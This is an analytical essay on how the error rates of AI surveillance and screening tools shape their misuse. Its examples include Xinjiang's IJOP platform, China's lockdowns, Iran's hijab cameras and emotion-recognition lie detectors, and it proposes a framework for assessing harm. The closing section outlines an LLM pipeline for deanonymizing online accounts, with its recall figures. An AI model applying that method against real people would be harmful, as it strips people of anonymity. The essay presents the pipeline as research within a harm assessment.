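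The dispute over whether the fears were reasonable is partly about how large *q*₁ is. Arrests of a few people out of thousands suggest a low chance of arrest, but detention and deportation can end an academic career. If deportation would cost a professor $1 million, even a 1% chance of it would be like a $10,000 charge for speaking. AAUP cites a 2026 Supreme Court decision that repeated an old remark that the value of the sword of Damocles, which in Greek legend hangs over a man's head by a single hair, is "that it hangs—not that it drops".

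In January 2026 Young declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. He also issued an order to protect the associations' noncitizen members from retaliation, but the appeals court suspended that order in April. The associations have also asked for an injunction because, they say, the government still denies that any policy exists and so does not consider itself bound to change anything. As of late November 2026, both sides had filed their written arguments and were waiting for a hearing date, according to the Knight Institute's page *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, which the associations' lawyers maintain.

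### Whether the bluff collapses

If people's fear of surveillance depends on what they believe it can do, a government that exaggerates its abilities risks being found out. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this exaggeration the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching them. Authoritarian governments present AI as all-seeing, and people then censor themselves far beyond what the state could monitor. The researchers argue that when people see the system fail, it loses its mystique and their fear can quickly turn into anger. They therefore recommend that supporters of democracy publicise its failures.

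They also warn that frightened people pretend to be loyal, which the economist Timur Kuran calls "preference falsification", and that rulers may mistake this for real support. A government that has frightened its critics into silence may thus learn of their anger only when they are already protesting in the streets.

The deterrence formula supports part of this argument. In the city with the terrorism software, people would lower their estimate of *q*₁ if they learned that most protesters escaped, and raise their estimate of *q*₀ if they learned that the software also flagged people who stayed at home. If they came to believe that it flagged 4% of protesters and 3% of everyone else, the incentive to stay at home would fall from $1,950 to $500.

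A newspaper might reveal that surveillance software had led police to arrest 50 peaceful protesters as terrorists, and that none had any connection with terrorism. The story would discredit the software, but readers would also learn that protesting can lead to arrest. Campaigners who publicise such mistakes may therefore spread the fear they hope to reduce, unless they also show how many protesters went home safely.

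The red health codes in Henan, one of Anastasopoulos and Lian's main examples, illustrate the difficulty. The scandal showed that a red code did not reliably mean a risk of infection, which must have damaged trust in the codes. It also showed that officials were willing to use the codes to stop people from travelling to a protest, so a bank customer who no longer believed in their medical purpose still had a reason to fear them.

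Anastasopoulos and Lian cite research on "algorithm aversion" to support the claim that visible errors weaken a system's hold on people. That research found that people who see an algorithm make mistakes can become less willing to follow its advice. But the participants could choose a human forecast instead. Someone the police have flagged has no such choice, because the penalty depends on whether officials act on the flag, not on whether she trusts it.

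The history of the polygraph also suggests that public criticism of an inaccurate test may not end its use or people's fear of it. The National Research Council published its findings in 2003, yet US intelligence agencies have continued to test applicants and employees. Someone who has read the report and considers the machine worthless may still dread the test, because she can lose a job or a security clearance if she fails.

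## Whether errors restrain repressive governments

People who learn that a surveillance system makes mistakes may still fear it, but they may also become angry enough to rebel. If wrongful arrests create enemies, punishing innocent people hurts even a ruler who doesn't care about them. In that case, the threshold rule's *c* (the deployer's own loss from acting against an innocent person) would never be close to zero for a dictator, and we should expect less harm from unreliable surveillance.

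Anastasopoulos and Lian, the political scientists who described the panopticon bluff, make the fullest case for this view. Their argument is somewhat persuasive where a government's mistakes affect much of the population. It fits Xinjiang poorly, because the Chinese government detained huge numbers of Muslims there on flimsy grounds and was able to crush most resistance.

### The calibration dilemma

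Any system that scores people for risk needs a threshold, and Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that every threshold is dangerous for an autocrat, a problem they call the calibration dilemma. If the threshold is low, the police punish many innocent people, whose families and neighbours learn that obedience does not keep anyone safe. If it is high, real opponents go unnoticed and have time to organise.

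Suppose a country has a million adults, 1,000 of whom would organise against the government. At a low threshold, the government's software flags 90% of these opponents and 5% of everyone else. At a high threshold, it flags 30% of opponents and 0.1% of everyone else. More accurate software could flag 90% of opponents and only 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Opponents flagged | Opponents missed | Innocent people flagged |
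|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 900 | 100 | 49,950 |
| High threshold | 300 | 700 | 999 |
| Better software | 900 | 100 | 999 |

With the original software, the ruler must choose between angering 49,950 innocent people and missing 700 opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to swing between the two, tightening control at sensitive moments and loosening it abruptly after a backlash. They call this "threshold whiplash".

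Having officials check each alert would reduce the mistakes, but Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that alerts would then pile up. How serious this is depends on the number of alerts. At half an hour each, the 50,850 alerts in the first row would occupy about 14 officers for a year, a small burden for a police state. If the software produced that many every week, checking them would take more than 700 officers.

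Anastasopoulos and Lian give three reasons why a ruler can't rely on getting the better software in the last row. Opponents are so rare that even a very accurate system flags far more innocent people than opponents. People also adapt, for example by leaving their phones at home or using coded language, so the software learns from behaviour that has already changed. Finally, officials distort the data by hiding incidents when their superiors want stability and inflating threats when their superiors want vigilance.

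The arithmetic in the first reason is correct, but it doesn't show that the dilemma stays equally severe. Most of the people flagged in the last row are still innocent, but there are only 999 innocent people flagged, a fiftieth as many as at the low threshold. A ruler could probably tolerate that. To survive, a ruler only needs to keep both kinds of error small enough, not achieve the perfect police state that Anastasopoulos and Lian call "mathematically out of reach".

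The other two reasons therefore matter more, because they limit how accurate the software can become. There is some evidence for them. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* argues that people living under repression hide what they think, so the data that governments use to train AI contains less useful information. An earlier abstract of the work, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports tests of censorship software in China. The software was less accurate where there had been more repression, and its performance fell further in a crisis, when the government needed it most.

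Even if accuracy has a limit, errors protect people only if they provoke a backlash that restrains the ruler. Anastasopoulos and Lian's evidence that this happens comes mainly from China and Iran.

### What ended China's lockdowns

For nearly three years the Chinese government tried to stop every outbreak of COVID-19 with mass testing, quarantine, lockdowns and the phone health codes that officials in Henan abused. Protests broke out in late November 2022, and on December 7 the government dropped most of the restrictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian present this as threshold whiplash. They argue that anger over the health codes' mistakes and rigid cut-offs built up into open protest. *The "Calibration Dilemma"*, a summary from Anastasopoulos's own university, the University of Georgia, goes further and blames the unrest on AI-enabled monitoring that flagged "enormous portions of the population"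 as potential risks.

The protesters complained mostly about the lockdowns themselves. *The A4 Movement* (Thornton, 2023) reports that the protests reached 21 provinces and more than 200 university and college campuses. The immediate cause was a fire on November 24 that killed at least ten people in a block of flats in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. Thornton writes that the exit doors had been welded shut from outside, which local officials denied. The authorities had kept the building under lockdown for over a hundred days, although they classed the area as low risk.

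Other deaths had already caused outrage online. A bus taking people to a remote quarantine centre at night crashed and killed 27 of them. A three-year-old boy in Lanzhou died of carbon monoxide poisoning after his family could not get emergency care because officials considered their area high risk. In Xi'an, a pregnant woman miscarried outside a hospital after staff kept her waiting for two hours because her negative test was not recent enough. Her case is the closest to what Anastasopoulos and Lian describe, since a fixed cut-off decided whether she could enter. But the staff were applying a cruel rule as written, and nobody had wrongly predicted that she was infected.

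A more generous reading treats a lockdown as a very low threshold, because everyone in a district counts as a possible carrier. Up to 300 million people were under some form of lockdown before the Communist Party's congress in October 2022, nearly all of them presumably healthy. On that reading the dilemma did appear, but a political decision caused it, not unreliable software. Better software would have helped only if officials had used it to confine fewer people, and they had good reason not to. By May 2022 the authorities had dismissed, demoted or otherwise disciplined more than 4,000 local officials over outbreaks, according to a Bloomberg count that Thornton cites.

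The protests were also probably not the main reason for the reversal. *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid* (Pei 2023), which Anastasopoulos and Lian cite, puts more weight on the economy and on the Omicron variant, which was spreading despite the restrictions. Manufacturing had shrunk for four consecutive months. Pei estimates that enforcing the policy added about $33 billion to public health spending in 2022, most of it paid by local governments already short of money. The party congress, which the leadership wanted to hold without an outbreak, was over. By November 10, before the protests, Xi Jinping was signalling a gradual relaxation. Pei concludes that the protests were a "marginal, albeit real" reason for the reversal, and that they turned a gradual exit into a sudden one.

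Thornton agrees that the protests were not the primary cause. Deng Yuwen, a former editor at a Communist Party newspaper, gave them more weight, telling the South China Morning Post that they had been a major political factor in speeding up the change. These views are compatible, because a government can decide to abandon a failing policy for economic reasons and still do so sooner because of protests.

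If so, the backlash reduced harm. Hundreds of millions of people regained their freedom of movement, probably weeks or months earlier than they otherwise would have. But the police detained or pressured some protesters, and the sudden exit caught hospitals unprepared. The government counted nearly 60,000 hospital deaths in little more than a month, a figure that is disputed.

### Iran's hijab cameras and the January 2026 uprising

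Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public. After the "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests of 2022, the government turned to cameras and software to enforce this law. Investigators for the United Nations reported in March 2025 that officials had used drones to monitor women and had installed face recognition at the gate of a Tehran university, according to AccessWDUN (2025). The investigators also described a police app called Nazer, which lets members of the public report the number plate, location and time when they see a vehicle carrying a woman with uncovered hair. UN Geneva's *HRC Press Conference* (2025) adds that the authorities vet the app's users first.

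A number plate identifies a car, so the owner may get into trouble for a passenger's bare head or a misread digit. But women defied the law because they objected to it, not because of such mistakes, and a camera that correctly identified an uncovered woman was enforcing what they opposed.

Iran also doesn't fit the assumption that dissent is rare. So many women went uncovered that the police could not punish them all, and the cameras would have failed even if most of their flags had been correct. As in a large protest, the women's numbers protected them much more than the software's errors did.

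Anastasopoulos and Lian's other example from Iran is the uprising of January 2026, which the cameras did not prevent. The uprising had little to do with surveillance errors. The UK Home Office's *Protests of December 2025 to January 2026* dates the first protests to December 28, when merchants in Tehran's markets closed their shops over inflation and the falling currency. The rial was down to about 1.4 million to the dollar, according to the Stimson Center. Protests then spread to about 200 towns and cities in all 31 provinces and turned against the regime.

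Iran's government cut off nearly all communications on January 8, and its forces killed thousands of people that day and the next. The government acknowledges more than 3,000 deaths, while other estimates reach 30,000, according to Asia Times. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, puts the toll at at least 6,000. Amnesty International's *What happened at the protests in Iran* (2026) reports that the authorities then arrested thousands more people and imposed night-time curfews in major cities.

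Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that surveillance did not keep the Iranian government safe, but its failure did not protect Iranians either. A government that cannot find the organisers of a protest may give up, or it may shoot into the crowd, which requires no identification. Unreliable software can therefore threaten a regime's survival and still leave the public worse off.

### The platform in Xinjiang

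The Chinese government set an extremely low threshold for detaining people in Xinjiang, a north-western region with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. From late 2016 it detained up to a million of them, by credible estimates, in camps for "political education". Police chose many of the detainees with help from the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which gathers data about residents and flags people for investigation.

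Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) is based on a copy of the mobile app that officials used to communicate with the platform. Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineered the app to find out what data it collected and what instructions officers received through it. The researchers didn't log in or connect to the police servers, so they learned much more about the app than about the central system.

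The platform drew on street cameras, some with face recognition, and on devices that detect nearby phones and computers. It also took in records from checkpoints, package deliveries and electricity meters. Officials visited homes and entered further details, including people's height, blood type and the colour of their car.

The app listed 36 types of person for special attention. They included people who had returned from abroad, had too many children, used an "abnormal" amount of electricity, had stopped using a smartphone, or had collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm". Another type was anyone who did not socialise with neighbours and seldom used the front door. The app also treated 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious. Much of the platform seemed to follow simple rules, such as requiring an officer to investigate if a car's driver was not its registered owner. Human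 Rights Watch could not tell whether the central system used anything more sophisticated.

Its flags were not closely tied to violence. *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (ICIJ, 2019), a leaked police bulletin from June 21, 2017, listed at least 4,122 people who had used the same identity card to open and close an account three times or more.

### One week of flags

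The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) also published *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2019), which shows what happened to people after the platform flagged them. The bulletin covers four prefectures in southern Xinjiang from June 19 to 25, 2017, when the platform sent local officials the names of 24,412 people flagged as suspicious.

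| What officials did | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent them to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| Could not detain them for the time being | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| Put them under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| Detained them as criminal suspects | 706 | 2.9% |
| Not stated | 419 | 1.7% |

The numbers of flagged people in the four prefectures add up to 24,612, 200 more than the stated total. The prefecture figures for preventive surveillance also do not match their total, but the two detention figures do add up.

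Officials detained about two thirds of the people flagged that week. The bulletin has no category for people whom officials had investigated and cleared, and at most a few hundred could have been cleared. If officials had kept up that pace for a year, they would have sent about 815,000 people to the camps. That is close to the estimate of up to a million, though nobody knows whether the week was typical.

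Local officials had some discretion. They detained about 92% of the people flagged in Hotan but only 32% in Kezhou. A difference that large probably reflects local pressure and capacity at least as much as how dangerous those people were.

The bulletin also lists problems with the data. Some of the people flagged had moved away, some had died and other people were using their identity documents, and some phones were registered under false names. The regional command still called the people whom officials could not check "risks within risks" and ordered officials to pursue them, where a more cautious police force might have concluded that the platform was unreliable. It was more lenient towards public employees, who could explain themselves to their employer and write a guarantee if checks found no problem with them.

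### The Aksu list

A leaked spreadsheet from Aksu, one of the same four prefectures, gives the reasons for individual detentions between mid-2016 and late 2018. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses the list of more than 2,000 names, all apparently Uyghur. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 of them as close relatives, and two experts judged the list authentic.

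Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10% of the detentions, but did not allege that any of these detainees had committed, supported or planned violence. About four in five of them were related to someone who had been detained for terrorism or extremism or had downloaded or shared forbidden material. About one in five, or 2% of the whole list, had supposedly downloaded or shared such material themselves. Most of the other people on the list had done something ordinary, such as travelling to another city, repeatedly switching off a phone or studying the Quran without permission, which one man had done in the 1980s.

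The platform must have had very low precision at finding terrorists, its stated target, but many of the facts it relied on were correct. A woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T was on the list for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. The platform had recorded their length to the second. When Human Rights Watch called the number, Ms. T's sister answered. The platform had correctly found a woman with a relative abroad, and the government had decided that this was a reason to detain her, so more accurate phone records would not have helped her.

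Arrests did not depend only on the platform. An official who had worked with it told Human Rights Watch that the authorities first arrested people for things like spreading terrorist videos, and then introduced quotas. After that, he said, "we began to arrest people randomly", including drunkards and people who argued with neighbours, and accused them of extremism. When the camps filled up, the authorities built more. A quota makes errors matter less to the police because anyone they arrest counts towards it. In the elimination model of Stalin's terror, such a goal can even make a less accurate system deadlier.

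The same official said that colleagues later stopped trying, because there were too many alerts to investigate properly, and asked leading questions instead. If the platform had lost track of a man, they asked whether he had been working in his fields, and when he said yes, they recorded that everything was fine. Anastasopoulos and Lian predict this distortion of data. It probably spared some people from detention, but only after a year or more of mass arrests, and it resulted from the officers' exhaustion rather than public resistance.

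### The Chinese government's account

The Chinese government has described the camps as vocational training centres meant to stamp out extremism, according to the Taipei Times (2020). Serious violence preceded the campaign, including the bombing of a market in Urumqi in 2014. In 2019 the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014, and officials have credited the campaign with ending the attacks. They have also claimed that their technology targets criminals "with precision".

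The Chinese embassy in London told The Guardian that the leaked bulletins were "pure fabrication and fake news", according to ICIJ's *About the China Cables investigation*. The experts who reviewed the papers for ICIJ were confident that they were genuine, and former detainees confirmed parts of them. Even if the campaign reduced terrorism, the government has not shown that this required detaining people like Ms. T, and its claim of precision is hard to reconcile with its own lists.

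In December 2019 a senior official announced that everyone in the camps had "graduated". Outsiders could not check this, and researchers found that many detainees had gone on to prison or coerced factory work. Foreign governments had by then begun to impose sanctions, which may have influenced the change. There was no visible sign that unrest in Xinjiang forced it. Anastasopoulos and Lian could reply that the anger is hidden and will come out later, as it did over the lockdowns, but delayed unrest would not help people who have already spent years in a camp.

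### Whether indiscriminate violence backfires

Research on civil wars helps explain why people resisted in some of these places and not in others. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas distinguished selective violence, which targets people for their own actions, from indiscriminate violence, which punishes whole villages or groups. He argued that indiscriminate violence usually backfires because obedience does not keep people safe, as with random flags, while the rebels can offer at least some protection.

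Kalyvas tested his wider theory on killings in villages of the Argolid, a region of Greece, during fighting in the 1940s. He found that selective killings were most common where one side was dominant but not in full control, because informers there felt safe enough to denounce people and the armed group still had enemies to find. Where both sides were equally strong, people were too afraid of revenge to inform. Accuracy depended on what people were willing to reveal, much as in Yang's argument about censorship software.

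A study of the Vietnam War by Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubín (2018) supports the idea of a backlash. US officials answered questions about the security of each South Vietnamese hamlet, and an early computer algorithm combined the answers into a score, which it rounded to a grade. American planners used the grades to help choose where to bomb. Hamlets just above and just below a rounding threshold were almost identical, but the ones with the worse grade got more bombs. Dell and Querubín compared them and found that bombing increased the communist insurgents' military and political activity.

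Jason Lyall found the opposite in Chechnya. Russian forces fighting separatist rebels there shelled villages between 2000 and 2005, often for reasons unrelated to rebel activity in those villages. Lyall matched shelled villages with similar ones that were not shelled, and compared the number of rebel attacks in the 90 days before and after. Attacks fell by about 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others. Shelling that killed more people did not provoke more attacks.

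Lyall's 2009 study counted attacks, so it does not show that the villagers became loyal to Russia. Some may have hated the army more but been less able to do anything about it. Three months is also a short time in which to look for revenge. But the finding seriously challenges the idea that brutality against the wrong people automatically weakens a government.

Kalyvas's theory is consistent with both results, because he accepted that indiscriminate violence may work when the rebels are too weak to protect anyone. The communists in Vietnam could offer villagers some protection and a way to fight back, while the Chechen rebels were losing to a much stronger army. Uyghurs in Xinjiang had even fewer options, with no sizeable armed movement to join, police posts on street corners, and little chance of getting a passport. By Kalyvas's reasoning, a government whose targets have so few options can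 make many mistakes before those mistakes threaten it.

All of this evidence comes from wars or their aftermath, and bombs are far more destructive than software that wrongly flags someone. It is better evidence about how people respond to undeserved punishment than about how a government would calibrate software.

### When the system finds the right person

If errors strongly restrained rulers, they would repress more when surveillance improved. Xu Xu tested something close to this in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, a study of digital surveillance in China. Rulers who don't know who their opponents are have to keep the whole population content, for instance with better public services, but if they can identify those opponents, they can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

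Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance systems, with counties that introduced them at other times as controls. Surveillance led to more spending on public security and more arrests of political activists, while the provision of public goods fell. Counties that adopt surveillance early may differ from others in ways the comparison misses. If the result is right, though, accurate surveillance harms both activists and everyone who relied on those public goods.

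In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used government purchase records and news-based data on unrest to examine whether face recognition helps Chinese authorities prevent protests. Local governments bought more of the technology after unrest in their area. To separate its effect from other differences between places, the researchers looked at days with weather that usually brings people out to protest. On those days, unrest rose less in areas that had bought more face recognition. News reports may miss protests, especially where censorship is effective, so the true effect could be smaller.

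In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) cite China Dissent Monitor counts showing that public dissent in China is still rising. They attribute much of it to unpaid wages, land seizures and similar grievances that surveillance cannot remove. Cameras may still reduce protest, since there might have been even more without them. Carrozza and colleagues also judge that surveillance in Xinjiang has worked as its operators intended.

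Moscow police used face recognition against a man who had done what they accused him of. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for peaceful protests. Police found pictures of him on the messaging service Telegram, identified him, and arrested him in the metro a week later. He said the officers told him face recognition cameras had picked him out. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, then about €280, for failing to notify the authorities of his demonstration.

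Glukhin complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in July 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Russian law did not require the police to record their use of face recognition, so he could not prove directly that they had used it on him. The court inferred that they had from how quickly they found him and from the government's failure to offer another explanation. It awarded him €9,800 in damages, but Russia had left the court's jurisdiction in 2022 and no longer carried out its new judgments.

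A correct match harmed him. Anastasopoulos and Lian, who cite his case as an example of legal resistance, accept that AI is much better at identifying a known person than at picking out unknown threats from millions. The dilemma they describe therefore gives little protection to people who have already made themselves visible, such as journalists, lawyers and anyone who protests under their own name. A police force can follow 500 known activists with few errors, without having to score the rest of the population.

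### When errors do restrain a ruler

The size of the group that suffers from the errors matters most. During the lockdowns, students, factory workers and middle-class families across China shared a complaint at the same time. By contrast, the Turkic Muslims of Xinjiang make up less than 1% of China's population. A government can largely avoid the calibration dilemma by setting a low threshold for a group like that and a high one for everybody else. In a country of a million adults, flagging 5% of a minority of 50,000 is devastating for the minority but affects only 2,500 people, or 0.25% of the country.

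Errors also restrain a government only if other people can see them. Residents of Urumqi filmed the fire from their windows, and the videos spread faster than the censors could delete them. But people detained in Xinjiang had no trial where a journalist could hear how weak the evidence was, and relatives abroad often lost contact with them. A majority that believes official reports about terrorists may even approve of the detentions.

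Victims have more influence if they can leave, because they can take their labour and taxes with them or join an opposition able to protect them. Moving can also save them from detention. The first problem in the bulletin's list was that flagged people had moved or were living elsewhere, which probably explains some of the 5,508 whom officials could not detain. The government understood this, since it had recalled passports and used the platform's checkpoints to stop people leaving their home areas.

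Finally, Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that AI can help a regime see more, but that the regime still depends on enforcers to carry out arrests, and they may shirk, defect or disobey. Mass errors should make this more likely, because officers are asked to arrest people they know to be harmless, sometimes their own neighbours. The Xinjiang official's account of false reports fits this. But the app also scored officials on their work, and the authorities detained those they thought disloyal. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that the Iranian government used foreign militias as well as its own forces, and foreign fighters are less likely to have relatives in the crowd.

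These conditions were mostly present during China's lockdowns, although the security forces showed no sign of a serious split. They were mostly absent in Xinjiang. Two Chinese campaigns and one Iranian uprising are too few to show how much each condition contributes. None of them guarantees restraint. Iran's government killed thousands of protesters even though they were numerous and highly visible.

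Even a successful backlash comes late, because anger over mistakes builds only after people have suffered from them. The lockdowns lasted nearly three years. Someone detained in the first month of a campaign does not benefit if errors end it in the thirtieth. An estimate of harm that is lowered to account for an expected backlash should still count everyone the government harms before the backlash takes effect.

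## How to assess misuse when a capability is unreliable

An assessor can't judge how much a tool's error rate limits misuse without knowing what the misuser needs from the tool. A poisoner needs a recipe that works, but an official looking for an excuse to arrest someone needs only a warning on a screen. Errors can therefore stop the poisoner while helping the official, because they can produce false warnings. An assessor should sort possible harms by what each requires, then ask what a particular deployer would do with the output.

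### What each harm requires

| What the misuser needs | Example | How far low accuracy lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|
| A correct result | A working weapon | A lot, unless the misuser can quickly spot errors and try again |
| One success among many cheap tries | Mass fraud | Roughly in proportion to the success rate, unless the misuser makes more tries |
| An official-looking output | A pretext for an arrest | Hardly at all while other people trust the tool, and errors may raise the risk |
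| People's belief that the tool works | Silence out of fear | Only if people hear about the errors and conclude that silence won't protect them |

Assessors are most likely to discount twice for unreliability when they assess fraud, once for the lower success rate and again for a lower chance of an attempt. Suppose a fraudster sends a million messages at a tenth of a cent each and takes $500 from each victim. The campaign costs $1,000, so two victims cover the cost. If a poor language model cuts the number of victims from 100 to 50, the harm halves, but the fraudster still makes $24,000 and has no reason to stop. The assessor should therefore halve the estimate for the lower success rate but not lower the chance of an attempt. If the model also makes messages so cheap that the fraudster sends three million, there will be 150 victims, more than the original 100.

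Fraudsters lose time on people who reply but never pay. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2012 that this is why some scam emails are so implausible, since an absurd story puts off everyone except the most gullible. A chatbot that handles the replies saves fraudsters much of that time.

Mass screening by a deployer who doesn't care about errors is like fraud in that a few hits make up for many misses. But a scam message that nobody answers does almost no harm, while a false positive in screening can put someone in prison. Low accuracy therefore lets some real targets escape detection but puts everyone else at risk of being wrongly flagged.

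Many tools can do several kinds of harm at once, so a single discount for the whole tool will usually be wrong. For a system that flags people, it is better to add up

total harm = (correct flags × harm per correct flag) + (wrong flags × harm per wrong flag) + harm to people the system never flags.

Better accuracy tends to raise the first term and lower the second. It can push the third either way.

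### Five questions about the deployer

The harm per flag depends on the deployer, and five questions bring out most of what matters.

1. Who pays for a false positive? If the deployer doesn't, errors will not restrain it.
2. What does the deployer do after a flag? A second look at a passport does far less harm than a night in a cell.
3. Can anyone undo the action, and how soon? London police can clear up a wrong face match in the street within minutes, but Angela Lipps spent more than five months in jail.
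4. Who can see the errors and contest them? Rahinah Ibrahim needed almost nine years to uncover the clerical error that put her on the No Fly List.
5. What does the tool add over the cheapest substitute? If a coin or a hunch would serve the deployer just as well, the tool adds little risk.

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, already contains a similar list. The Act puts extra requirements on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text, shows the eleven criteria that the European Commission must consider before it adds a use to the high-risk list, none of which mentions accuracy. The criteria include the imbalance of power between the deployer and the people affected, whether those people can opt out, how easily someone can correct or reverse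 the outcome, and whether the law offers redress.

*Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) describes a comparable process, proposed to the Council of Europe, an international human rights organisation. A project team would first examine the context in which people will use a system, then work with those affected to judge how severe the harm could be and how victims could get a remedy. This should work well for a team that wants to avoid harm, but a deployer who intends harm will not answer the questions honestly. An assessor of misuse therefore has to answer them from outside, using the deployer's legal duties, budget and past conduct.

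### An emotion reader for police interrogators

Suppose a company sells police interrogators a camera system that is supposed to show when a suspect is lying. It measures facial movements and labels the person calm, angry or afraid. Its accuracy at detecting lies is close to chance.

That level of accuracy is realistic. A 2019 review of research on faces by Lisa Feldman Barrett and other psychologists found that adults scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl for other reasons. *Recital 44* of the EU's AI Act cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition, because expressions vary between cultures, between situations and even within one person. According to Marda and Jakubowska, of the human rights groups ARTICLE 19 and EDRi, the UK's Information Commissioner has warned that such tools may never work. Even a camera that detected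 fear perfectly would be a poor lie detector for an interrogator, because innocent people are also afraid in police stations.

The evidence on sales is patchier and mostly several years old. In 2021 the Chinese company Taigusys told The Guardian that about 300 prisons and detention centres in China had its emotion-recognition system. The same year the BBC reported an unnamed software engineer's claim that he had installed emotion-recognition cameras in police stations in Xinjiang. He described officers testing the system on Uyghurs strapped into restraint chairs. The software displayed a pie chart in which red stood for a negative or anxious state of mind, and he said its purpose was to prejudge people without credible evidence. Taigusys had a reason to exaggerate its sales and the engineer is a single witness, so neither account shows how common the practice is.

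The European Union funded iBorderCtrl, a related experiment that tested an automated lie detector for travellers. In 2019, journalists reported that one of them had answered its 16 questions truthfully at the Hungarian border and that the detector had classified four of the answers as lies.

To estimate the harm from the camera system, suppose a police force questions 1,000 suspects a year, of whom 300 are guilty and lie about it and 700 are innocent and tell the truth. The system flags 55% of the liars and 45% of the honest people. The easiest substitute is the officer's own judgment, which is no better. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined more than 200 studies and found that people identify 47% of lies and mistake 39% of true statements for lies.

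| Who gets harder questioning | Guilty | Innocent | Share guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspects the officer disbelieves | 141 | 273 | 34% |
| Suspects the software flags | 165 | 315 | 34% |
| Suspects whom either one picks out | 228 | 465 | 33% |

If the software replaced the officers' hunches, 42 more innocent people a year would face harder questioning. But an officer who already suspects somebody is unlikely to stop because the software rates that person as calm. If officers press everyone picked out by either their hunches or the software, and the two make their errors independently, the increase is 192. If harder questioning makes an extra 4% of innocent people confess, the software would then cause about eight more false confessions a year, whereas a perfect lie detector that officers trusted would cause none.

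The 4% is invented, but there is good evidence that false proof can lead people to confess falsely. In 1996 Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel accused students of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key, which none of them had done. When a supposed witness supported the accusation, 94% signed a confession, compared with about half of those without a witness. The students risked far less than a criminal suspect does, but in 1973 police in Connecticut told 18-year-old Peter Reilly that he had failed a polygraph test about his mother's killing, and he began to doubt his own memory and confessed. A jury convicted him, and the state dropped the case only after evidence emerged that he had been elsewhere.

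The five questions make the system look worse. The suspect bears most of the harm from a false positive, while the police may get a confession that closes the case. A flag leads to longer or harsher questioning, and perhaps detention. The police can release a suspect, but a signed confession is very hard to take back because judges and jurors struggle to believe that an innocent person would confess.

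Errors would also be hard to expose, since nobody can check what a suspect really felt. The seller may keep its test results secret as well. Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition* reports that in September 2023 the EU's highest court refused access to documents about iBorderCtrl to protect commercial interests.

The best argument that the software is fairly harmless comes from the fifth question. US police may generally lie to adult suspects about the evidence, so an officer there can claim that a suspect failed a lie detector test without having a lie detector. The software makes more difference in England, where courts can exclude a confession that police obtained by inventing evidence. An English officer who confronted a suspect with a real but worthless score would not be inventing anything. Officers may also believe the score and press a suspect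 much harder than they would if they were bluffing.

Low accuracy should therefore not lower an assessor's estimate of the harm to innocent suspects, but it should remove nearly all concern that the police will be able to read people's minds. The overall risk then depends on who buys the capability. It is modest for a police force that films every interview, admits lawyers and discloses each score to the defence, in a country whose courts refuse to hear such evidence. It is severe, almost regardless of the error rate, for a force that holds people in secret.

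### Whether more accuracy would help

A more accurate lie detector would spare many of those innocent suspects, which would be a clear improvement in an ordinary burglary investigation. But it would not help a dissident when the police ask for her friends' names, because she could conceal less from it.

Research on anonymous internet accounts shows the same conflict, and how quickly a harm estimate that was lowered because of a model's errors can become outdated. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can identify the person behind an account. In one test, the researchers took 987 profiles from LinkedIn, where people use their real names, and tried to find each person's account among about 89,000 on the technology forum Hacker News. They knew the right answers because these users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles.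 Before the test, they had a model remove the links, names and other direct identifiers.

The method first has a language model summarise what each account reveals about its owner, such as jobs, cities and interests. A program turns the summaries into lists of numbers and finds the 100 accounts most similar to each LinkedIn profile. One model then picks the most likely account or none, and a stronger model checks the choice and assigns it a confidence level. The user can trade recall for precision by ignoring matches below a chosen confidence level. The table compares this method with an older one that matches lists of attributes without a language model.

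| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older attribute matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similarity search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search plus models set to low reasoning effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| Search plus models set to high reasoning effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

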